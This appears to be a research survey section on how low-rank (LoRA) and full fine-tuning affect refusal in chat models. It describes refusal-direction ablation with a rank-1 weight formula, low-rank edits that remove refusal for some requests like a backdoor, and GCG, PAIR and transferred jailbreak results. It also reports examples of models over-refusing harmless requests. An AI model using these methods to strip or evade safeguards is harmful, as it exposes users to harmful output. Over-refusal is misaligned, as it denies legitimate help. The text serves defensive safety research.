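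A rank-1 update has the form c·baᵀ, where a and b are unit vectors. It multiplies the input's component along a by c and adds the result along b. The table shows the refusal signal after several updates.

| Update to W | Rank | Plain request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0, refuses | 1.2, refuses |
| Multiply the topic entry by six | 1 | 2.0, refuses | 1.2, refuses |
| Remove a quarter of the refusal entry | 1 | 1.5, refuses | 0.9, answers |
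| Remove the whole refusal entry | 1 | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Shrink both entries by a tenth | 2 | 1.8, refuses | 1.08, refuses |

The largest update in the table has no effect on refusal because it acts in a different direction. The rank-2 update does less harm than either of the rank-1 updates aimed at the refusal entry because it is small. Removing a quarter of the refusal entry makes the jailbreak work, but a test with plain requests would show no change.

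The update's effect also depends on the input direction a. An update that subtracts 1.5 times the topic entry from the refusal entry lowers the refusal entry of the request (1, 2) from 2 to 0.5, and the model answers it. A harmful request on another topic, (0, 2), keeps its refusal entry of 2. A low-rank update can therefore remove refusal for only some requests, as a backdoor does.

### How many directions refusal needs

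In a transformer, each token has a long vector, called the residual stream, that the layers read and add to in turn. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged this vector over each set. They used the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction" r̂ for each model. When they erased the component along r̂ throughout the network, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r̂ to the vector during harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

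Arditi and colleagues then built the erasure into the weights. Each matrix W that writes to the residual stream became

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

which changes it by a matrix of rank 1, like the update in the example that removes the whole refusal entry. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the ASR for Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B it rose from zero to only 22.6% with the default system prompt, but the edited model reached 79.9% without that prompt. In Llama-2, then, the edit left something that a system prompt could still use to produce refusals.

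Later work found more than one direction involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025, that many different directions can each control refusal and that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Typical pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Erasing the safety direction removed most refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported ones.

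The extra directions don't seem to work as backups for safety. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) erased one direction in each of four models, and the attack success rate rose sharply in all of them. The first two premises of the damage argument are therefore well supported for harmful requests. Training can also produce low-rank updates that weaken refusal, as Lermen and colleagues showed with LoRA.

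### Adding refusal with a low-rank update

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their scores in mathematics, science and programming. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept most of their reasoning ability. On the 14-billion-parameter model, higher ranks did not improve the balance between safety and reasoning ability.

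Rank 1 here means one direction per matrix. That model has 48 layers with three feed-forward matrices each, so the update contains 144 separate rank-1 changes. It was still far more concentrated than the full fine-tuning update, which had a stable rank between 40 and 100 in most layers. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions that matter in a matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another, and the sizes of these pieces are its singular values. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Full fine-tuning therefore used dozens of directions per matrix to do what one direction per matrix could do.

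Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyse a simplified linear model in which LoRA damages an existing ability in proportion to

(rank used − rank the new task needs) / dimension of the existing ability.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman use this to explain why reasoning, a high-dimensional ability, survives safety training. The same argument suggests that unrelated LoRA training could damage refusal more easily than reasoning, if refusal has a low dimension. For example, a rank-8 update for a task that needs rank 1 has an excess rank of 7, which is small relative to an ability of dimension 700 but large relative to one of dimension 10. This is an inference from a linear model, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test this case or jailbreaks.

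Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested jailbreak prompts after training three instruction-tuned models to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA lowered the ASR on one benchmark from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data lowered the ASR to 0.05%, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3, probably in part because the model had begun to refuse harmless questions. These results seem to conflict with those of Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who found that LoRA lost its advantage when they gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The two studies measured different abilities, which may explain the disagreement.

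Mou and colleagues attribute their result to the direction of the LoRA update for refusal, which was largely orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights and so interfered little with the model's existing abilities. Because of this separation, later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks may leave refusal intact, but someone may also be able to remove refusal without harming those abilities.

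### Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions that safety training uses. They trained a Llama-2 7B model for safety, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and kept only the largest rank-1 pieces of the difference. With six pieces per matrix, the ASR on plain requests was within one percentage point of the fully trained model's.

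Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned on school mathematics and measured what share of the total weight change since before safety training lay in the top directions. The share fell, and models in which it fell further tended to lose more safety. They conclude that fine-tuning erodes the safety directions, but the share can fall without any erosion. Suppose the safety part of the change has length 3 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5 and the share is 0.6. If fine-tuning adds a component of length 5 at right angles to both, the total length becomes √50, or about 7.1, and the share drops to 0.42, even though the safety part still has length 3.

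Their intervention is better evidence that these directions matter. They amplified the top six directions in each matrix before fine-tuning. The model then gave harmful answers to 7% of plain requests instead of 52% after training on Dolly, and to 9% instead of 32% after training on Alpaca. Accuracy after mathematics training was only 0.6 points lower.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that such directions are specific to safety. They fine-tuned five models on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the top directions of the safety training. This made the mathematics models better at mathematics and the harmful models more harmful than keeping an equal share of the update in random directions did. When they removed the top directions from an update trained on a mix of both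 kinds of data, mathematical skill and harmfulness fell together.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to any change along these directions, which would also explain why amplifying them worked for Perin and colleagues. The damage argument survives this objection because it requires only that refusal depend on a few directions, which other behaviors can share. But neither the mathematics updates nor the harmful ones were concentrated in the sensitive directions. Benign training seems to change the model along them about as much as chance would predict, but with a larger effect than an equal change along other directions would have.

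Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts produce activations in overlapping regions. This does not necessarily contradict the findings of Arditi and colleagues, because two groups of vectors can vary along the same directions and still have different averages.

### How LoRA updates differ from full ones

The second premise of the preservation argument, that a narrow change leaves most behaviour intact, has fairly good support. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. Long training on raw code with full fine-tuning produced updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. They did not measure this for instruction tuning, which is more common. After instruction tuning on code, the average score on three tests of common sense and science was 0.51 with LoRA at rank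 64 and 0.41 with full fine-tuning. Forgetting increased with rank, and on mathematics LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

LoRA forgets less partly because it learns less. At rank 256, however, it matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less, while on mathematics full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The model was not a safety-trained chat model, so we can't tell from these tests whether fine-tuning affects refusal the way it affects common-sense reasoning.

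*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the largest rank-1 pieces of each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing pieces, while LoRA added new ones, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. To test whether these caused forgetting, the researchers shrank the largest intruder dimension in each matrix of a model trained on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256. Shrinking it to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by 0.1%.

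This seems to clash with the explanation from Mou and colleagues, in which directions unlike the original weights spare old abilities. But an intruder dimension is only unlike each original direction individually, and it can still interfere with many old abilities. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them.

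LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, even at equal accuracy, but it forgot more at high learning rates. It also deteriorated faster when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row and merged the update after each one. Repeatedly fine-tuning a chat model this way might therefore weaken its refusals more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though the study measured other abilities.

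More recent work weakens the idea that LoRA is safe because it changes little. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized instruction datasets if it covers all the layers and uses a learning rate about ten times higher. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA causes substantial forgetting, and that penalizing changes to important weights reduced it by about four percentage points. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention and finds signs of an abrupt shift from remembering to forgetting as the update grows, which fits the two-dimensional example.

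The effects of rank and update size are easy to confuse in experiments. The LoRA update (α/r)BA is α times the average of r rank-1 terms, which all start from the same random distribution. If α is fixed, the expected change after the first step is therefore the same at every rank, and Thinking Machines found that early learning curves at different ranks were almost identical. But many users follow Biderman and colleagues and set α to twice the rank, which makes the expected first change proportional to the rank. It is then four times as large at rank 16 as at rank 4.

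There is little direct evidence on how LoRA rank affects safety. *SPQR* (2025), a study of image generators, reports that safety loss increased with rank between 4 and 16. Taraghi and colleagues found the opposite tendency in language models over the same range, but it was not statistically significant. If refusal weakens in the first few steps of training, rank should make little difference at a fixed α.

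### Where fine-tuning pushes the update

The last premise of the damage argument is easiest to confirm when the training data is harmful. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked a small set of refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during LoRA training on ten harmful examples. The signal that harmful requests produced along these directions weakened steadily, and the directions rotated. A growing share of the push from training lay along them as the ASR rose. Training on harmful examples directly favors weaker refusal because it rewards compliance. Benign examples don't reward compliance with harmful requests, and these measurements don't establish how much training on them weakens refusal.

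Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether protecting specific layers would preserve refusal. They trained six chat models on harmful examples with LoRA, then copied internal states from each original model into its fine-tuned version, one layer at a time. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth, about layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then repeated the training with every layer up to and including that region frozen. After 100 harmful examples, refusal was still close to zero in all six models, and the depth at which copying restored it in Llama had moved to layers 27 and 28.

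Freezing gave some protection. Another judge, Llama Guard, rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models, and when 5% of the training data was harmful, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests. When 15% was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14%. Full fine-tuning with the same layers frozen also destroyed refusal, so the failure is not specific to LoRA.

Lee and colleagues also removed the two largest rank-1 components from finished LoRA updates. This restored refusal in four models whose attention layers had been trained briefly, which suggests that the damage can lie in two directions of a rank-16 update. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker defeated it by deliberately spreading the damage over more directions.

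Several methods try to steer fine-tuning away from refusal. RefusalGuard freezes the model's weights and trains small low-rank edits to its internal states. If δ is such an edit and P projects onto the refusal directions, training adds a penalty proportional to

‖Pδ‖²,

so edits along the refusal directions are costly and edits elsewhere are free. On Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, Asif and Amiri report ASRs close to those of the starting models, with competitive performance on the intended tasks. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) protects a safety-sensitive subspace during LoRA training, and SaLoRA is another variant of LoRA with a similar aim. *CSULoRA* (2026) corrects the update afterwards: it keeps the part that agrees with an estimated safety subspace and shrinks the rest.

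These results support the view that an update's direction matters, but any penalty or correction also makes the update smaller. A control with a random subspace of the same size, which Ponkshe and colleagues used, would help separate the effect of direction from that of a smaller update. Lee and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because protection that works in ordinary fine-tuning may fail against someone who knows about it.

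### Predictions for gradient and prompt attacks

Both arguments are about refusal in general and give no reason to expect gradient attacks and prompt attacks to fare differently. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of attack work through the same mechanism. Coalson and Hong measured the refusal signal under six jailbreaks, including the black-box attack PAIR and GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string to add to the request. All six weakened the signal, by up to 83%. Arditi and colleagues had already found that GCG-style strings suppress it.

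Both kinds of attack should therefore succeed about as often as before if a fine-tuning update leaves the refusal directions unchanged, and more often if it weakens the signal along them. These are inferences, because Coalson and Hong did not measure models before and after benign fine-tuning.

The increases need not be equal, even with a shared mechanism. Let m be the margin by which a plain request exceeds the refusal threshold, and s the amount by which an attack lowers the signal. The attack works when s is greater than m. If fine-tuning reduces the margin by δ, the attack gains the requests for which

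m − δ < s ≤ m,

in other words, its narrow misses. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and narrowly misses on 10, while a prompt attack succeeds on 10 and narrowly misses on 30. After fine-tuning, their ASRs are 70% and 40%, so the prompt attack has gained three times as much from the same internal change. Starting points this far apart are realistic. On the original Llama-2 7B, Coalson and Hong report an ASR of 58% for GCG, 11% for PAIR and between 1% and 10% for the other four attacks.

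The rotation of refusal directions that Asif and Amiri observed could also affect gradient attacks and fixed prompts differently. An attacker with gradients from the fine-tuned model can search for a prompt that suits the new directions, while a fixed prompt was written for older models. Gradient attacks would then remain more effective than fixed prompts, with PAIR perhaps in between because it revises its prompts in response to the model's answers. Conversely, a task update that leaves refusal unchanged might help only prompt attacks, by making the model better at following long instructions or fictional frames. Both predictions are also inferences.

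A starting model with several independent routes to refusal should be harder to damage in any of these ways. Coalson and Hong trained models to refuse even after each refusal direction found so far had been removed, which reduced the average attack success rate over the six attacks to 1.6%. A LoRA version that trained about 5% of the parameters worked as well as full fine-tuning. If the damage argument is right, a later low-rank update would have to weaken several directions at once to undo this protection, and gradient and prompt attacks would both gain less from that update.

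## Gradient-based attacks on fine-tuned models

An attacker who has a fine-tuned model's weights can use its gradients to search for a jailbreak tailored to that model. Researchers usually test this attack with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG's success rate depends on how safe the model is and how well the search went, and fine-tuning can change both.

### What GCG searches for

GCG adds a string of tokens s to a harmful request q and looks for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with an agreeing opening y, such as "Sure, here is". *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as the negative log-likelihood of that opening:

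L(s) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the weights of the model under attack. There are far too many possible strings to try them all, so GCG uses gradients to choose promising token replacements.

The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun to agree. The loss does not measure harm, so a judge decides afterwards whether the full answer is harmful.

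The loss depends on the model's weights θ, so a string that works on one model may fail on another. Testing a fine-tuned model against an attacker who has its weights therefore requires a new search on that model. Reusing a string found on the starting model tests it against an attacker who has only the starting model's weights, which is the threat *One Leak Away* (2025) examines.

### How fine-tuning can change the search

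Suppose the agreeing opening has ten tokens and the model before fine-tuning gives each a probability of 10%. GCG's starting loss is then about 23. If fine-tuning raises each probability to 20%, the loss falls to about 16, and the search begins closer to its goal. The loss can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. A model fine-tuned on terse answers may comply with harmful requests but rarely begin with "Sure, here is", so GCG would start further from its target even though the model is less safe.

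A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but replacing a token is a large one. The prediction is useful only if the loss changes at a fairly steady rate over that distance, and fine-tuning may make the rate more or less steady. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that GCG became harder to optimise on models after defensive fine-tuning and adversarial training, though it could still succeed. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports lower success rates on larger models and attributes this to more complex loss surfaces. The three models tested came from three different families, so size may not be the cause.

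Coalson and Hong tested whether an agreeing opening leads to a harmful answer by writing the first 5 to 25 tokens of such an answer into the model's reply and letting the model continue. Their safety training lowered this attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but results varied widely. Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers 83.5 to 87.5% of the time, although GCG succeeded on only 1% of requests. The training had made it hard to get that model to begin with agreement, but had done little to stop it from continuing with a harmful answer once it did. In Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, the forced opening led to a harmful answer at most 5.5% of the time. GCG's success rates on those three models were 1 to 3%, so testing with GCG alone would not have revealed how much they differed from Llama3-8B.

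Tan and colleagues found that counting every answer that opens by agreeing as a successful attack greatly overstated GCG's effectiveness, compared with having GPT-4o judge the answer's meaning. If fine-tuning changes how a model opens its answers, this scoring method could show a change in safety where there is none.

### LoRA training on six datasets

In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues ran gradient attacks on the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after fine-tuning it with LoRA on six datasets separately. They used the same LoRA settings for every dataset (rank 16, α of 32, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵) and stopped training when the loss reached 1.3, aiming to keep the amount of training comparable. Pandey and colleagues presented the same main results at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

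The researchers attacked each model with GCG and two other gradient-based searches for token strings, AutoPrompt and PEZ. They allowed each attack five attempts on each of 80 HarmBench requests, and a classifier judged the answers. They also tested the models on all 400 HarmBench requests without an attack. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Training data | Examples | Plain requests | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ |
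|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 17.0% | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 17.5% | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 17.0% | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Legal | 500 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 17.8% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Harmful (LAT) | 4,948 | 57.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| Harmful (CB) | 4,994 | 62.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% |

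Training on harmful answers clearly made the model easier to attack. Pandey and colleagues also conclude that legal and cybersecurity training increased vulnerability, but the evidence is weak. The rise of five percentage points under GCG means that the attack succeeded on 15 of the 80 requests instead of 11. Even if only those four answers changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance about one time in eight.

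The results by topic don't suggest that the subject of the training data mattered either. Compared with the starting model, the cybersecurity model answered one more request about cybercrime, two more about copyright and one more about manipulation. The legal model answered three more about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, and one fewer about cybercrime. PEZ attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B showed a similar pattern, with rises of at most 1.2 points after benign or domain-specific training and 17 to 31 points after harmful training.

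The GCG strings do not seem to have raised the rate of harmful answers. The starting model gave harmful answers to 17% of plain requests and 13.8% of requests with a GCG string. After training on the first harmful dataset, the rates were 57% and 35%. The plain and GCG rates come from different sets of requests, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the large increases after harmful training probably reflect the loss of ordinary refusal, and the GCG string probably sometimes prevented an answer that the model would otherwise have given.

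Pandey and colleagues also ran a stronger attack during training. It optimises the input vectors directly instead of searching for tokens, which requires control over the model's internal inputs. It succeeded on 62.5% of requests on the starting model. After 500 steps, the rate was 57.5% for legal training, 60% for engineering, 65% for Alpaca and 70% for cybersecurity. The two harmful datasets gave 70% and 68.8%. Legal training coincided with four more successes under GCG and four fewer under this attack, which is consistent with noise.

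The records of this attack also help to separate the three effects of fine-tuning. In nearly every run, the loss fell to about 0.001, so the model was almost certain to produce the target text. Even so, the judge rated roughly a third of the answers harmless, so producing the target text often didn't lead to a harmful answer. After harmful training, the area under the loss curve was about a quarter to a third smaller than after most of the other training, while the number of steps needed was similar. This suggests that the loss was lower early in the search, which would be expected if the model was already more likely to comply.

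The study compares datasets and has no full fine-tuning arm, so none of its results isolates an effect of LoRA. It also doesn't report how much each figure would vary between fine-tuning runs.

### Which features of the data mattered

To find out why some datasets did more damage, Pandey and colleagues measured 13 features of the training data and correlated them with ASR. ASR tended to be higher when answers were longer and when prompts and answers were more toxic (correlations of 0.70 to 0.71), and also when the wording of prompts was more varied (0.61). It tended to be lower when prompts were more positive (−0.66) and when the wording of answers was more varied (−0.71). Readability and the similarity between prompt and answer had no significant correlation with ASR.

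The reported p-values for these six features, all below 0.01, are too low. They are consistent with a sample size of 18 (six datasets times three attacks), but the features vary only between datasets. With six independent points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does.

The effects of these features are also hard to separate. The two harmful datasets have the most toxic prompts, and their answers average 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 45 to 65 for the Alpaca, engineering and legal datasets. Longer texts repeat more words, so the apparent benefit of varied wording may mostly be a benefit of short answers. Either apparent benefit could also reflect the fact that two of the datasets teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

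Pandey and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. The cause was a dataset feature, the intermediate variable was drift (the change in the model's internal states between checkpoints), and the outcome was the ASR at those checkpoints, measured with the attack on input vectors.

For prompt toxicity, 93% of the estimated effect passed through drift (p = 0.005). For answer toxicity, most of the estimated effect was direct, but its p-value is 0.588, so the data are compatible with no direct effect. The paper nonetheless describes this result as clarifying the link between harmful answers and attack success. The total effects of the six features have p-values between 0.039 and 0.047, which is weak support when one study tests six features on six datasets.

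Over the first 50 steps, drift was 16 times as large on one harmful dataset as on the legal data, and 72 times as large on the other harmful dataset. Stopping at the same training loss evidently did not equalise how much the models changed. The domain-specific datasets may have done little damage because of their content or because they barely changed the model. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying one feature, such as toxicity, while holding answer length and drift roughly constant.

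### Fine-tuned image models

Gradient attacks are more reliable on images than on text because pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps instead of jumping between tokens. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025), a paper from the computer vision conference ICCV, used such attacks on images to compare seven fine-tuning methods, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, across 231 models.

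They started from one image classifier, a vision transformer, and fine-tuned it to recognise the categories in several new datasets. During training they repeatedly attacked it with projected gradient descent, which looks for the small change δ to an image x that most increases the loss on the correct label y:

max L(x + δ, y), with every pixel changed by at most 1/255 of its range.

Robustness here means accuracy on the altered images. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps under four of the methods, including LoRA and full fine-tuning. Robustness rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Comparing two methods at a single step could therefore favour whichever was nearer its peak robustness.

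To avoid this, the researchers plotted robustness against accuracy throughout training. For each method, they kept the points that no other point beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
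| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| BitFit (bias terms only) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Adapter (small added layers) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter (compressed adapters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Linear probing (final layer only) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

LoRA had a better trade-off than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets, mostly by small margins, and a worse one on Caltech-256. BitFit and Compacter did best. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the ranking, since linear probing also trains very few and did worst on three of the five datasets.

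The paper's theoretical argument that training more parameters should reduce robustness is flawed. It represents full fine-tuning as doubling the relevant weights of a linear classifier. Doubling them all doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, so it can't change its robustness. The paper reaches a different conclusion because it counts the same features twice, as if they were independent.

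These results carry over to chat models only in part. The image model wasn't trained to refuse requests, and the attack aimed to cause a wrong label rather than a harmful answer. The early rise in robustness probably has no counterpart in a chat model, which starts with its refusals in place. An image model with a new, untrained final layer gets almost everything wrong, so its accuracy under attack starts near zero. The attack also made changes too small to notice, while a GCG string can be any sequence of tokens. The study is more useful as a guide to testing than as a ranking of methods, because it shows that robustness to a reliable gradient attack can change a great deal during fine-tuning and that both the method and the dataset affect how it changes. It doesn't include black-box attacks.

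### Why a failed search does not prove robustness

GCG can reach its step limit without finding a string that works, even when one exists. Apart from errors by the judge, the ASR is therefore a lower bound on the share of requests that an attacker with the weights could get the model to answer, and how far it underestimates that share can differ from model to model.

GCG success rates can differ widely between set-ups. Coalson and Hong report a rate of 58% on Llama2-7B, while *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 2% on Llama-2. The two tests used different requests and may have differed in other ways, including how long each search ran. This 56-point gap is much larger than most differences between fine-tuning methods that a researcher might hope to detect. GCG can also understate vulnerability within a single set-up. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before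 They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) used stronger searches to raise success rates from near zero to as high as 96% on models fine-tuned to resist hidden instructions.

Black-box attacks offer a check on white-box results. Anyone with the weights can also send ordinary prompts, so a model can't be safer against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one, though measured success rates often suggest that it is. In Coalson and Hong's tests, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal states, cut GCG's success rate on Gemma2-2B from 59.5% to 3.5%. The success rate of PAIR, which needs only the model's answers, fell from 31% to 15%. An attacker with the weights could get at least 15% of the requests answered by running PAIR, so GCG's 3.5% understates the model's vulnerability.

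One cause of such results is gradient masking, in which training leaves gradients that point the search in unhelpful directions even though inputs that break the model still exist. Suppose GCG succeeds on 20% of requests after LoRA training and 30% after full fine-tuning. LoRA may have preserved more of the model's tendency to refuse, or it may have produced a loss that is harder to search. The second explanation is more likely if longer searches from several starting points close the gap. If the gap persists under those searches and under attacks that don't use gradients, it is better evidence of a real difference in safety.

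An attack that directly changes input vectors had a 62.5% success rate at eliciting harmful answers from Llama 3.1, compared with 13.8% for GCG. Those vectors need not correspond to any tokens, so the higher rate doesn't establish that GCG missed strings a user could type.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning under recomputed attacks

No published study appears to have trained a chat model on the same ordinary data with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then run a new gradient search on each result. The closest is Coalson and Hong's comparison of the two methods for safety training. They trained Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B both ways and measured the average ASR over GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts using the model's output probabilities), and a set of human-written jailbreaks. They recomputed all but the human-written jailbreaks for each trained model.

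Attack success rates (ASRs) for LoRA and full fine-tuning were within about 0.6 percentage points of each other. The researchers set the learning rate separately for each method, and the LoRA runs used rank 128 and a rate about 17 times that of full fine-tuning. The LoRA models also answered more harmless requests (97.2% against 95.2% on Llama3-8B and 94.4% against 86.1% on Gemma2-9B), so the similar ASRs don't come from these models refusing more requests overall.

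The result is weak evidence about GCG in particular. An average difference of 0.6 points over four attacks could come from a difference of 2.4 points on GCG alone, or from a larger one if another attack moved in the opposite direction. More importantly, full fine-tuning had already brought the average down to about 1%, which left almost no room for LoRA to do better. The comparison also doesn't show whether the two methods do equal damage when the training has another purpose.

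He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared full fine-tuning with another low-rank method, representation fine-tuning. This method freezes the weights and learns small edits to the model's internal states. They trained language models that classify text to resist strings added to the input. Their method trained about 0.01% of the parameters and saved 29.6% of the computation per step, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness. The saving came partly from computing the training attacks on a smaller, pruned model, so the low-rank restriction may not account for all of the lost robustness.

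The position of the edits also mattered. Editing only the last token's internal state left the classifier vulnerable, because attention still carried the effect of earlier attacked tokens past the edit. Editing a longer stretch of tokens at the end of the input worked much better. Two parameter-efficient methods that train equally few parameters could therefore differ in robustness because they act on different parts of the computation.

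*SaLoRA* (2025) reports GCG results for several LoRA variants on Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B, and the variant designed to preserve safety resisted the attack best. However, the attack strings came from searches on Vicuna and Llama-2, so the test did not use the gradients of any of the models being compared.

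## Attacks carried over from the starting model to its fine-tuned versions

An attacker can compute GCG strings on a public chat model and try them unchanged on a private model fine-tuned from it. This attack uses the public model's gradients but not the target's, so it is neither purely white-box nor purely black-box.

### Which label applies to which model

*One Leak Away* calls this attack white-box for the starting model and "no-box" for the fine-tuned one. No-box is stricter than black-box because the attacker never sees an answer from the target while preparing the prompt.

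| Attack | Needs from the starting model | Needs from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG recomputed on the fine-tuned model | Nothing | Gradients |
| PAIR | Nothing | Answers |
| GCG carried over | Gradients | Nothing |
| Fixed prompt written by a person | Nothing | Nothing |

The attacker also has to know which public model the target was fine-tuned from. Some companies announce this, and published tests can identify the source from the target's answers with over 90% accuracy. Using such a test requires querying the target, so the attack is then no longer strictly no-box.

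Testing a carried-over attack shows only whether a string that worked on the starting model still works on the fine-tuned one. If the string barely overcame the starting model's refusal, a small change in the weights may stop it from working, even if the change has nothing to do with safety. Carried-over attacks can therefore succeed less often after fine-tuning without the model becoming any safer.

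### How many strings survive ordinary fine-tuning

*One Leak Away* fully fine-tuned eight safety-trained chat models on each of five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The models refused nearly all plain AdvBench requests before and after fine-tuning. The table gives GCG's success rates on 100 AdvBench requests, with the last two columns averaged over the five fine-tuned versions.

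| Starting model | GCG on the starting model | Same strings on the fine-tuned versions | GCG recomputed on the fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 65.0% |
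| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 70.2% |
| Average | 48% | 21.9% | 49.8% |

The middle column counts only strings that worked on both the starting model and the fine-tuned version. Dividing it by the first column gives the share of working strings that still worked after fine-tuning, which was 46% overall and ranged from 36% to 56% across models. The middle column leaves out strings that worked only on the fine-tuned version, so the total rate of harmful answers may be somewhat higher.

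Full fine-tuning hardly changed how often a new search succeeded, but it disabled more than half of the old strings. A company that tested its private model only with the old strings would see their success rate fall from 48% to about 22% and might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

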